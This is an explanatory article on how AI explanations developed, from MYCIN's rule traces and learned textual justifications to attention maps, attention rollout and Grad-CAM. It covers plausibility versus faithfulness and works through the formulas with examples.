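# The development of AI explanations from text alone to text with attention maps

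## What it means to explain a model's decision

An explanation of an AI model's decision is an account of why the model gave its answer. It can be a sentence, a picture that marks parts of the input, or both. Developers use explanations to find errors and biases, while doctors and others who act on a model's answers use them to judge whether a particular answer is good enough.

Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a hot dog and asks, "Is this a healthy meal?" The model answers "no", writes that the picture shows a hot dog with toppings, and highlights the hot dog in a copy of the photograph. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduces its system with this example and a second photograph, for which the model answers "yes", writes a sentence about vegetables, and highlights the vegetables but not the bread. Each sentence is a *textual explanation*. Each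 highlighted photograph is an *attention map*, which shows the numerical weights the network gave to different parts of the image. Together they make a *multimodal explanation*.

Answering a written question about an image is called *visual question answering* (VQA). In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed an open-ended version of the task and collected more than 760,000 questions about some 250,000 photographs and cartoon scenes, with ten human answers to each question. The questions range from "How many slices of pizza are there?" to "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" Almost nine in ten answers are a single word. Because one-word answers include no reasons, VQA is a convenient task for studying explanations.

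### Why a neural network needs a separate explanation method

If a programmer had written the meal program by hand, it might contain the rule "if the dish includes processed meat, answer no". To explain an answer, the program could print the rule it had just used. The printout would show the step that led to the answer, but not why processed meat is unhealthy. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, worked like this. Scott, Clancey and colleagues observe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that where the rules themselves show why the program acted, an explanation can consist of printing them in English.

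Nobody writes rules for answering questions into a neural network. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's answers match a set of examples, and the network then computes the answer to a new question from those numbers. Park and colleagues' system turned each photograph into a 14-by-14 grid with 2,048 numbers in every cell, about 400,000 in all. It combined these with numbers that encoded the question and picked the highest-scoring of 3,000 possible answers. A printout of the numbers and calculations would be complete and accurate, but it would not help someone who wanted to know what was wrong with a photographed meal.

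*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways to explain why a network labels a photograph of a water bird "western grebe". *Introspection* describes what happened inside the network, such as "filter 2 has a high activation", while *justification* describes the bird, such as its red eyes. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues built a system that writes justifications because these may be more useful than a literal report on the network to people without a detailed knowledge of computer vision.

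The sentence about the hot dog is a justification in this sense because it gives a good reason for answering "no". It may not describe how the network reached that answer, and much of the difficulty in the subject comes from this possible mismatch.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and explanation correctness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined an explanation's *plausibility* as how convincing it is to people and its *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects what produced the model's answer. They complained that many researchers conflated the two. *Explanation correctness* is how much of an explanation's description of the input is factually true, whether or not the model relied on it. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) defined it in *Fool Me Once?* for a study of AI advice on chest X-rays, in which three expert radiologists rated the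 correctness of the explanations on a seven-point scale.

Most people would find the explanation of the hot dog photograph plausible, and it is correct, because the picture contains a hot dog. It may still not be faithful. The network might have answered "no" because of a paper tray under the food, if most of the training photographs with paper trays had the answer "no".

Each property can appear without the others. Suppose we change the case so that the thing in the bun is a roasted carrot covered in mustard, which looks like a sausage at a glance, and the network's answer depended on the tray. The sentence about a hot dog is still plausible, but it is false about the food and leaves out the tray.

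Suppose a network is asked whether a meal is healthy, and its explanation reads "there is a ketchup bottle at the edge of the picture". The object is a red candle, but the network processed it as a ketchup bottle, and this tipped the answer to "no". The explanation is faithful to how the network reached its answer, but it is false, and few people would accept a ketchup bottle as proof of an unhealthy meal. An explanation that reads "the napkin is white" could be correct but convince nobody and have no bearing on how the network reached its answer.

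Whether the answer is right is also a separate question. In one of the X-ray cases from Kayser and colleagues, the model correctly identified aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs), but the radiologists rated its explanation poorly. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but they rated its explanation highly. A model could likewise call the hot dog healthy and support this with a true remark about the lettuce on top.

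The properties also need different evidence. To measure plausibility, researchers ask people, or compare a model's highlights with highlights that people have drawn. Anyone who has the photograph and can recognise the food can check correctness. Faithfulness is harder to assess, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot assess it at all, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

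They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. They imagine a system that answers questions about a text, highlighting random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking ones would accompany the right answers. Yet the highlights would not reflect how the system reached any answer.

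Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one could do harm in a courtroom. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in itself.

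Complete faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation short enough to read must leave out most of the model's arithmetic. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking when a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or kind of input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still considers measuring this degree an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and the indirect tests rest on differing assumptions. The results of these tests can also vary between tasks and models.

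### Explanations after the answer and reasoning before it

The order in which a model produces its answer and its explanation limits what the explanation can reveal. Sun writes the possible orders as probabilities. Let $x$ be the input (here the photograph and the question), $\hat{y}$ the answer and $z$ the explanation. A *predict-then-explain* system draws the answer from the input, and then draws the explanation from the input and the answer:

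$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

The meal system works this way. It answers "no" before it writes the sentence about the hot dog, so the sentence cannot have influenced the answer. In training, the system learned to write sentences that fit whatever answer it receives, right or wrong. Park and colleagues show this with a picture that the system mislabelled as "vacuuming". The map highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner, and the text justified the wrong label.

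An *explain-then-predict* system reverses the order:

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z)$$

*Chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, has the same form. For the meal, the model might write that the bun holds a sausage and that sausages contain a lot of salt and fat, so the answer is no. Researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to get better answers, and only later became interested in it as an explanation.

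Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but does not have to. In the formula, the answer depends on $x$ as well as on $z$, so a model could derive "no" directly from the photograph and write a chain of reasoning that happens to reach the same answer. Sun also warns that coherent reasoning may be a rationalisation even when it comes before the answer. Such reasoning is therefore a better candidate for a faithful explanation than a justification written afterwards, but it still needs testing.

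### Vision-language models

Park and colleagues trained their system for two narrow tasks, VQA and recognizing human activities in photographs. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text, and a single model can caption a photograph, answer questions about it or follow instructions that refer to it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder typically cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. In the design described in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a small connecting network converts each list into the format the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then processes the squares and the question as one sequence and writes its reply one piece at a time.

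A user can get a textual explanation from a VLM by asking for one. The model writes it by the same process as the answer, and the user can ask for it before or after the answer. An attention map still requires a separate computation.

The shared process does not make the text faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the usual training of large language models favours explanations that people find convincing over ones that reflect what the model did. Most evaluations of these explanations have also favoured convincing ones. For the meal question, a modern VLM's fluent paragraph about processed meat is therefore weaker evidence about the model's reasons than it appears.

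### A short chronology

- 1973 to 1977: The first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, already included a command that displayed the current rule in English. By 1975 users could also type WHY and HOW to trace a chain of rules, according to the developers' own history in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*.
- 2015: Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built a network that captioned photographs, and they published an attention map for each word of a caption. They also used the maps to get an idea of where mistaken captions came from.
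- 2016: Hendricks and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first method for justifying a deep network's visual classifications in natural language. Their subject was bird species.
- 2016 to 2018: Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Attentive Explanations*, combined a written justification with attention maps in one system. The revised version of 2018 contains the healthy-meal example.
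- Since 2021: General models have replaced systems built for one task. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the line from CLIP (2021), which learned to match images with text, through LLaVA (2023), which learned to follow instructions about images, to the present design of a visual encoder attached to a language model.

Rule-based programs produced explanations in words decades before anyone drew an attention map, but in neural networks the maps came first. Attention maps for image captioning appeared in 2015, a year before written justifications of bird classifications. The two lines of work developed in parallel until researchers joined them at the end of 2016. In 2018, Park and colleagues described earlier explainable models as offering either a picture of attention weights or a written justification.

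*A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2024) divides the history differently, into four eras: 2000 to 2009, 2010 to 2016, 2017 to 2021 and 2022 to 2024. The boundaries follow milestones in model-building, such as the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so they give little indication of which form of explanation came first. Starting in 2000 also leaves out MYCIN. Research on text-only models went in the opposite order, according to Sun, starting with highlights on the input words and moving on to free-form written explanations.

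## Explanations in text alone

MYCIN explained its decisions by printing its rules, and these explanations matched how it reached those decisions more closely than most later explanations do. Researchers had to train neural networks to write explanations, first on descriptions and then on reasons that people had given. Large language models can write their reasons on request.

### Rule traces in MYCIN

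MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism causing an infection. It searched for rules that could achieve the goal, and the conditions of those rules became new goals. When it needed a fact about the patient, it prompted the doctor, who could type WHY before answering.

Scott and colleagues print a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. In shortened and simplified wording, the reply to WHY was:

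- Purpose of the question: to find the category of ORGANISM-1.
- Already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen).
- Still open: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.
- Conclusion if the patient did not: strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.
- Rule: RULE037.

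A second WHY moved one step up the chain, showing that the category mattered because RULE003 used it to identify the organism. HOW moved down the chain, showing that MYCIN had used RULE027 to conclude that the organism was facultative, and that the doctor had supplied the gram stain in answer to question 11.

The English came from templates. Programmers built the rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English phrase that had blanks to fill in. A line of code that compared the gram stain with the value GRAMNEG became "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the display was at first a debugging tool that showed the rule as raw code, but the team then realised that an English version would be useful to doctors.

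During a consultation, MYCIN also stored a *history tree* of each goal, the rules it had tried and why any rule had failed. This let it explain why it had not reached some other conclusion, by showing what had blocked the rules that would have led to it.

An explanation from MYCIN consisted of the rule the program had used, translated into English, and a record of when it had used it. MYCIN could read its rules but not the code that selected and applied them. Programmers wrote their own knowledge of that code into the explanation routines, so a later change to the code could have made the explanations wrong.

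Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found a bigger gap when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print this rule but could not justify it, because nobody had entered the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN also could not explain why it checked for meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial. The person who wrote the rule had simply listed the conditions in that order. Many doctors could not explain why the rules they followed were correct either.

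A faithful trace can thus still omit what the reader wants to know. Templates nevertheless remained common long after MYCIN. Cambria, Malandri and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on XAI and natural language explanations*, reviewed 70 papers from 2006 to 2021 and found that most systems with natural-language explanations still filled in templates. Templates are easy to control, but the resulting text can sound unnatural.

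### Justifications learned from descriptions

Hendricks and colleagues' bird system learned to write its own sentences. Its sentence generator received 8,192 numbers that an image classifier had computed from the photograph, along with the species that the classifier had predicted. From these, it produced the words that follow "This is a western grebe because".

The generator had two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of the items so far. The first took in the previous word. The second combined the first network's output with the image and the species, and gave every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system drew a word according to these probabilities and repeated the process until it drew an end marker.

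Ordinary caption training teaches such a generator to predict the next word of sentences that people wrote about each picture. Its captions can be accurate without explaining anything. For example, a description of a large bird on the water with a white neck and a black back fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross, but leaves out the grebe's red eye, which distinguishes the two.

Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for wording specific to the species. During training, the generator wrote a whole sentence $\tilde{w}$, and a separate network tried to name the species from the sentence alone, without the photograph. The reward was the probability that this network gave to the correct species $C$:

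$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w})$$

Training minimised a combination of two terms:

$$L_R - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right]$$

Here $L_R$ is the ordinary caption error, which falls as the generator gives higher probability to the human sentences. The second term is the average reward, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because the reward applies to a complete sentence, it can favour combinations of details. For example, an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird, although neither detail alone identifies the species.

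Two experienced bird watchers compared sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs, ranking them from 1 (best) to 5. The full system had the best average rank, at 2.78, a modest improvement over the 3.11 of a version that received only the image and was trained without the reward. The sentence-reading network named the right species from 59% of the full system's sentences and 22% of the image-only version's, but this comparison is less informative because training had rewarded the full system when the network got the species right.

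The training sentences are the main reason to doubt that the output gives the classifier's reasons. People who knew nothing about the classifier wrote them to describe the birds, and Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences do not explain why a bird belongs to its species. A writer might mention a red eye because it is striking, while the classifier recognised the bird mostly by the shape of its neck. The reward does not solve this problem, because it favours details that would let a reader identify the species, whether or not the classifier used them.

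The shared image data and the predicted species link the text to the decision, but the species name can lead the generator to describe features the photograph does not show. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it a picture of a cliff swallow labelled "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species, it described a red belly and a blue head.

In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to correct such errors. They had the older system write 100 candidate sentences, matched phrases such as "red beak" to regions of the photograph, and trained another network to score how well each sentence fitted the photograph. This makes an explanation more likely to be correct about the bird, but not more faithful to the classifier's calculations, because the scoring network checks the sentence only against the photograph.

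### Learning from human reasons

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected reasons instead of descriptions. It started from an existing set of 570,000 sentence pairs, in which the first sentence implies the second (*entailment*), rules it out (*contradiction*) or does neither (*neutral*). Crowd workers saw a pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote an explanation of the label.

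In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult in black holding a stick, and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the worker explained that someone holding a stick is using their hands, so they are not empty-handed.

The team collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. They searched for explanations that merely repeated the two sentences in stock phrases, and had workers replace the 11% that matched. They estimated the remaining error rate at just under 10%, based on a sample of 1,000. Park and colleagues collected similar reasons for answers about photographs.

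Part of the motivation was that networks can often find the label by a shortcut. For example, words such as "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair gave the right label in 66 of the first 100 test cases. When Camburu and colleagues trained a similar network to write explanations from the second sentence alone, only about 7 in 100 explanations were correct. Correct explanations are therefore much harder to produce by shortcut than correct labels. However, a system could choose its label by the shortcut and then write a good explanation for it.

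In Camburu and colleagues' predict-then-explain system, a classifier chose the label, and a generator then received that label as the first word of its explanation. In their explain-then-predict systems, one network wrote an explanation from the sentence pair, and a second network chose the label from the explanation alone. One of these systems used attention, which let the generator weight the input words differently for each word it wrote.

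| System | Correct labels | Correct explanations (hand-checked sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | none written |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation, then label, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Writing an explanation after the label barely lowered accuracy, but only about a third of the explanations for correctly labeled examples were correct. Writing the explanation first lowered accuracy by about two percentage points but produced better explanations. The order may not fully account for this improvement, because the label-first system was tuned for correct labels and the two explanation-first systems for the text of their explanations.

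The explanation-first design ties the words to the decision more tightly than the general explain-then-predict formula does, because the second step leaves out the input $x$:

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid z)$$

Everything that affects the label has to pass through the explanation. This works for e-SNLI because the human explanations nearly always reveal the label. A network given only those explanations predicted the correct label 96.8% of the time.

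Even so, the label may depend on the explanation's phrasing rather than its reasoning. One generated explanation was that three firemen "are putting out of a subway station", which "doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire". Camburu and colleagues marked it as incorrect because of one wrong word, yet the second network chose the right label, "neutral", possibly from the words "doesn't imply" alone.

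The skill also failed to carry over to other kinds of text. Camburu and colleagues tested the label-first system on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many genres of speech and writing. It chose the right label for 57% of the pairs, but in a hand-checked sample of those it labelled correctly, only about 2% of its explanations were correct. Most were nonsense or off-topic.

### Self-explanation and chain of thought in large language models

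A large language model needs no special training on explanations and can produce its answer and its reasons together. Sun writes this joint production as

$$(z, \hat{y}) \sim p_\theta(z, \hat{y} \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's trained numbers. The same numbers produce the answer and the explanation, whereas the bird system had one network for the species and another for the sentence.

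Reasons the model writes first can affect its answer because each piece of text it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Early users got a chain of thought by asking the model to work step by step or showing it worked examples. According to Sun, this substantially improved answers to arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems.

A model that writes both the answer and the explanation can still give reasons that do not fit its answer. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which the vision-language model LLaVA, after extra training on explanations, was asked what some orange vehicles at an airport were for. It correctly answered "air traffic", but then explained that the vehicles were shuttles for passengers, which was one of the wrong options.

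Liang and colleagues also measured how much the order matters. They gave LLaVA and another small open model, Qwen2.5-VL, the same instructions and changed only whether the reasons or the answer came first. On easy questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL gave the same answer in both orders 91.5% of the time. When the task was to judge whether a photograph supported or contradicted a sentence, its answers for contradictions matched in only 58% of cases. It scored 79 out of 100 when it gave its reasons first and 52 when it gave its answer first, on a measure that penalises both missed contradictions and false alarms.

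Giving reasons first had mixed results. In a task matching captions to very similar images, Qwen2.5-VL did better with reasons first on one set of captions (71.5% against 42.5%) and worse on the other (55.5% against 82.5%). These models are much smaller than today's leading ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the results suggest that asking for reasons first can change the answer, so the explanation may be for a different answer from the one the model would have given without it.

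Some evidence suggests that self-explanations do carry information about the model that wrote them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's explanations of its own answers with a different model's explanations of the same answers, and found that the model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour in all five model families tested. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that self-explanations also helped people predict a model's answers to altered questions. However, an explanation can be useful for prediction without being faithful.

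### What text conveys well and badly

Words can describe a feature that is missing. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that explains why a bird does not belong to a similar species. The 2016 system had described a blue-winged warbler as a yellow bird with a black wing and a pointed black beak, which could also fit a common yellowthroat. The newer system added that the bird was not a common yellowthroat because "it does not have a black face". A highlight on the warbler's face would not show that black was the missing colour. The system's explanations were not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning.

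Comparisons are also easy to put into words, for example that Laysan albatrosses have white throats and yellow bills, while sooty albatrosses have black throats and bills. Text can also single out one property of a highlighted part. In an example from *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), the picture highlighted a bird's wing, and the added text identified the wing's pattern as the property that most influenced the model.

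General knowledge often lies outside the picture. Liang and colleagues give the example of a cake with the number 30 on it. A highlight can mark the number, but it takes words to explain that numbers on birthday cakes usually give someone's age. Highlights also don't explain causes. A doctor who sees "tetracycline" and "age 7" highlighted in a patient's record still has to know what the drug does to growing teeth, which a sentence could explain.

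Text is much worse at giving an exact location. A reader told about "the small crack near the top of the window" may have to search for it, especially if there are several cracks, while an outline on the photograph immediately shows which one is meant.

Shape is also hard to describe in words. *SCOUT* (2020) compares a green violetear (a hummingbird), which has a "needle" bill, with an indigo bunting, which has a "cone" bill. These words give the general shape, but not how long, thick or curved each bill is. Marking the bills in two photographs lets the viewer see the difference.

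Posture is also hard to describe in words because it depends on the positions of many body parts. "A dancer leaning forward with one arm raised" fits many poses. A full description would need the angle of every limb, whereas a photograph with the dancer's body outlined shows the pose at a glance.

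## How attention maps are computed

An attention map, usually drawn as a heatmap, shows a network's *attention weights*. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how heavily the next step of the network's calculation draws on each part of the input. Drawing a map for the 2015 captioning network took little more than enlarging a small grid of weights. A modern model produces millions of weights for a single image, so whoever draws the map has to decide which ones to use and how to combine them.

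### Scores, weights and values

Suppose a network divides an image into four patches and must combine them into one summary before it answers a question. Each patch has a list of numbers, called its *value vector*, that it can add to the summary.

The network first gives each patch a score. In most current models, it computes the score from two further lists of numbers. The *query* encodes the information sought at the current step, and the *key* encodes the information the patch can supply. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, compare the query to a question asked of the input. The network multiplies the query and key entry by entry and adds up the products, so the score is high when the two lists have large entries of the same sign in the same places.

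Scores can be any size, and a function called *softmax* turns them into weights that are all positive and add up to 1. If patch $i$ has the score $s_i$, its weight is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The summary $c$ is then the weighted sum of the value vectors $v_i$:

$$c = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

If the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The first patch would be by far the brightest in an attention map. To see what each patch adds to the summary, suppose each value vector is a single number, with 0.1 for the first patch, 2 for the second and 0 for the others.

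| Patch | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.610 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.225 | 2 | 0.449 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |

The second patch has little more than a third of the first patch's weight but contributes about seven times as much, so anyone who saw only the map would wrongly conclude that the first patch contributes more.

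Real models show the same effect. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT, a language model that gives large weights to full stops, commas and the marker that separates two passages. The vectors that these weights multiply were short, so the punctuation and the marker added little. For the separating marker, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning the higher the weight, the shorter the vector tended to be. The paper therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

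Softmax weights always add up to 1, which helps explain why a punctuation mark can get a large weight. If all four patches had a score of 0, each would get a weight of 0.25, even if the image contained nothing relevant to the question. When no position has useful information for a step, the weight still has to go somewhere, and a position with a short vector adds little to the output.

### From a grid of weights to a heatmap

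Xu and colleagues' captioning network computed attention weights once for every word of a caption. A convolutional network, which detects patterns by sliding small filters across an image, first reduced a 224-by-224-pixel photograph to a 14-by-14 grid with 512 numbers in each of its 196 cells. A recurrent network then wrote the caption. Before each word, a small scoring network compared every cell with the recurrent network's running summary of the caption so far, and softmax turned the 196 scores into weights. The weighted sum of the cells helped determine the next word. The weights changed with every word because the running summary changed.

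This version is called *soft attention* because it blends all the cells. Xu and colleagues also built a *hard* version, which uses the weights as probabilities to pick a single cell at random. Soft attention is easier to train because every step is smooth, so the scoring can be adjusted to reduce error in the same way as the rest of the network. The training data did not label which part of a photograph went with which word.

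Two details of the design affect how to read the maps. During training, a penalty pushed the network to spread its weights evenly over the photograph as it wrote a caption, so some of the weight on a patch of sky may reflect the penalty rather than any use of the sky in choosing a word. The network also multiplied each weighted sum by a number between 0 and 1 that set how much the image as a whole counted for the next word. The map leaves this number out, so a word like "of", which the network could mostly guess from the words before it, gets a map with the same total weight as "giraffe".

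To draw the heatmap, the team enlarged the grid 16 times in each direction, so that each cell covered a square of 16 by 16 pixels. They then blurred the result, which gives the bright areas their soft edges. The map looks more precise than it is, because the 512 numbers in a cell depend on a region larger than its square, and the regions of neighbouring cells overlap heavily. A square can therefore be bright because of something just outside it.

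### Layers, heads and words in a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the *transformer*, the design behind today's language and vision-language models. It does away with the recurrent network and relies on attention to move information between positions. Every position, whether a piece of a word or an image patch, has its own query, key and value. Stacked into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they give the formula

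$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each row of $QK^{\top}$ holds one position's scores for all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing as the keys get longer. With keys of 64 numbers, as in the original transformer, products of 16, 8, 0 and 0 become the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0 from the patch example. Without the division, the first patch would get 99.97% of the weight.

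A transformer repeats this calculation in every layer, using several parallel *heads* with their own queries, keys and values. ViT-Base, a widely used image classifier, has 12 layers of 12 heads. It divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and adds one extra position, which it uses to predict the class. Each head therefore produces a 197 by 197 table of weights. The whole model produces about 5.6 million weights, but a heatmap with one value per patch can show only 196 values.

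Many people draw only the attention weights from the last layer, which is closest to the answer. But by then the position that started as the fifth patch also holds information from many other patches, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that part of the photograph. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer text model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In their examples, the weights were almost uniform above the third layer. Early layers have more distinct patterns, but those layers are further from the answer.

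The heads pose a similar problem. Vaswani and colleagues observed that different heads learned different tasks, and that many seemed to follow the structure of the sentence. Averaging the heads counts one that is irrelevant to the answer as much as one that determines it. Picking a single head with a sensible-looking pattern is worse, because the choice then depends on what the viewer thinks the model should have used.

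Making a map also requires choosing a row of the table. For an image classifier, the obvious choice is the row for the extra position. A model that writes text has a row for each word piece, so an answer can have as many maps as it has word pieces.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed *attention rollout* to trace the weights in the upper layers back to the original input. It averages the heads in each layer and then accounts for the *residual connection*, through which each position keeps its old vector and adds the result of attention to it. Rollout represents the old vector by the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and gives it half the weight:

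$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ is the averaged table of weights in layer $l$. Multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers gives the rollout:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Take a model with two tokens (input positions) and two layers. Each row shows how one token divides its weight between token 1 and token 2:

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

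Averaging each with the identity matrix gives

$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and the product is

$$R = \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}0.52 & 0.48\\ 0.24 & 0.76\end{pmatrix}$$

A map of the last layer alone would give token 2 a weight of 0.8 for the final state of token 1. Rollout gives it 0.48, the sum of the weights of two routes. Information from token 2 can move to token 1's position in the first layer and stay there in the second (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12), or it can stay at token 2's position in the first layer and move in the second (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36).

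In the verb model, rollout's final scores matched the effect of blanking out each word much better than the last layer's raw weights did. But rollout makes severe simplifications. It assumes that old and new information always mix half and half. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) notes that it also omits the value vectors, the rescaling between layers and the parts of the network that transform each position separately. Rollout would be wrong about the four patches in the same way as a map of the raw weights.

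Depth also makes the map for one position hard to tell apart from the map for any other, because the rows converge. In the example, the two rows' first entries differ by 0.7 after one layer (0.8 against 0.1) and by 0.28 after two (0.52 against 0.24). Biccari and colleagues measured the same convergence in transformers that estimate people's age from their blood chemistry and other metabolic data, though they use rollout to study how attention spreads information through a model, not to explain its predictions.

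Models that write text add a further distortion, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that, without a correction, this would favour the start of the input. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and instead found large false highlights on the last two image patches.

Rollout also produces the same map for every answer, because its formula doesn't include the answer. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" is identical to the map for "dog". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges this but still defends rollout on the grounds that the attention weights are part of the calculation that led to the answer, so a map built from them is closer to that calculation than one worked out backwards from the result.

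### Grad-CAM

Methods that work backwards from the result use *gradients*. A gradient measures how much an output would rise or fall if one number in the network increased slightly. The simplest method computes the gradient of an answer's score for every pixel, but the resulting maps tend to be noisy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead computes gradients for a late layer of a convolutional network, where the numbers represent larger patterns such as parts of objects.

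Such a layer consists of many *feature maps*, each a coarse grid that shows where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Let $F^k_{ij}$ be the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, let $Z$ be the number of cells, and let $y^c$ be the network's score for answer $c$. Grad-CAM first computes the average gradient over each feature map, which serves as its importance:

$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$$

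It then adds up the feature maps, multiplied by these importances, and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k^c F^k\right)$$

Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether the hot dog is a healthy meal. One feature map responds to sausages and has an importance of 0.5. Another responds to lettuce and has an importance of −0.3, because more lettuce would lower the score for "no". A cell on the sausage, with values of 4 and 1 in these maps, gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. A cell on the lettuce, with values of 0 and 5, gets −1.5, which is set to 0. The heatmap highlights the sausage and leaves both the lettuce and the tablecloth dark.

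Grad-CAM produces heatmaps without using attention weights, and Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to captioning and visual question answering networks that had no attention mechanism. Its heatmaps look like attention maps because they too start as a coarse grid, often 14 by 14, which software then enlarges and smooths. Both are called *saliency maps*, a general term for heatmaps that score parts of the input by importance. An attention weight is a quantity the network used to compute its answer, whereas a Grad-CAM value is an estimate, made afterwards, of how a part of the image affected the score for that answer.

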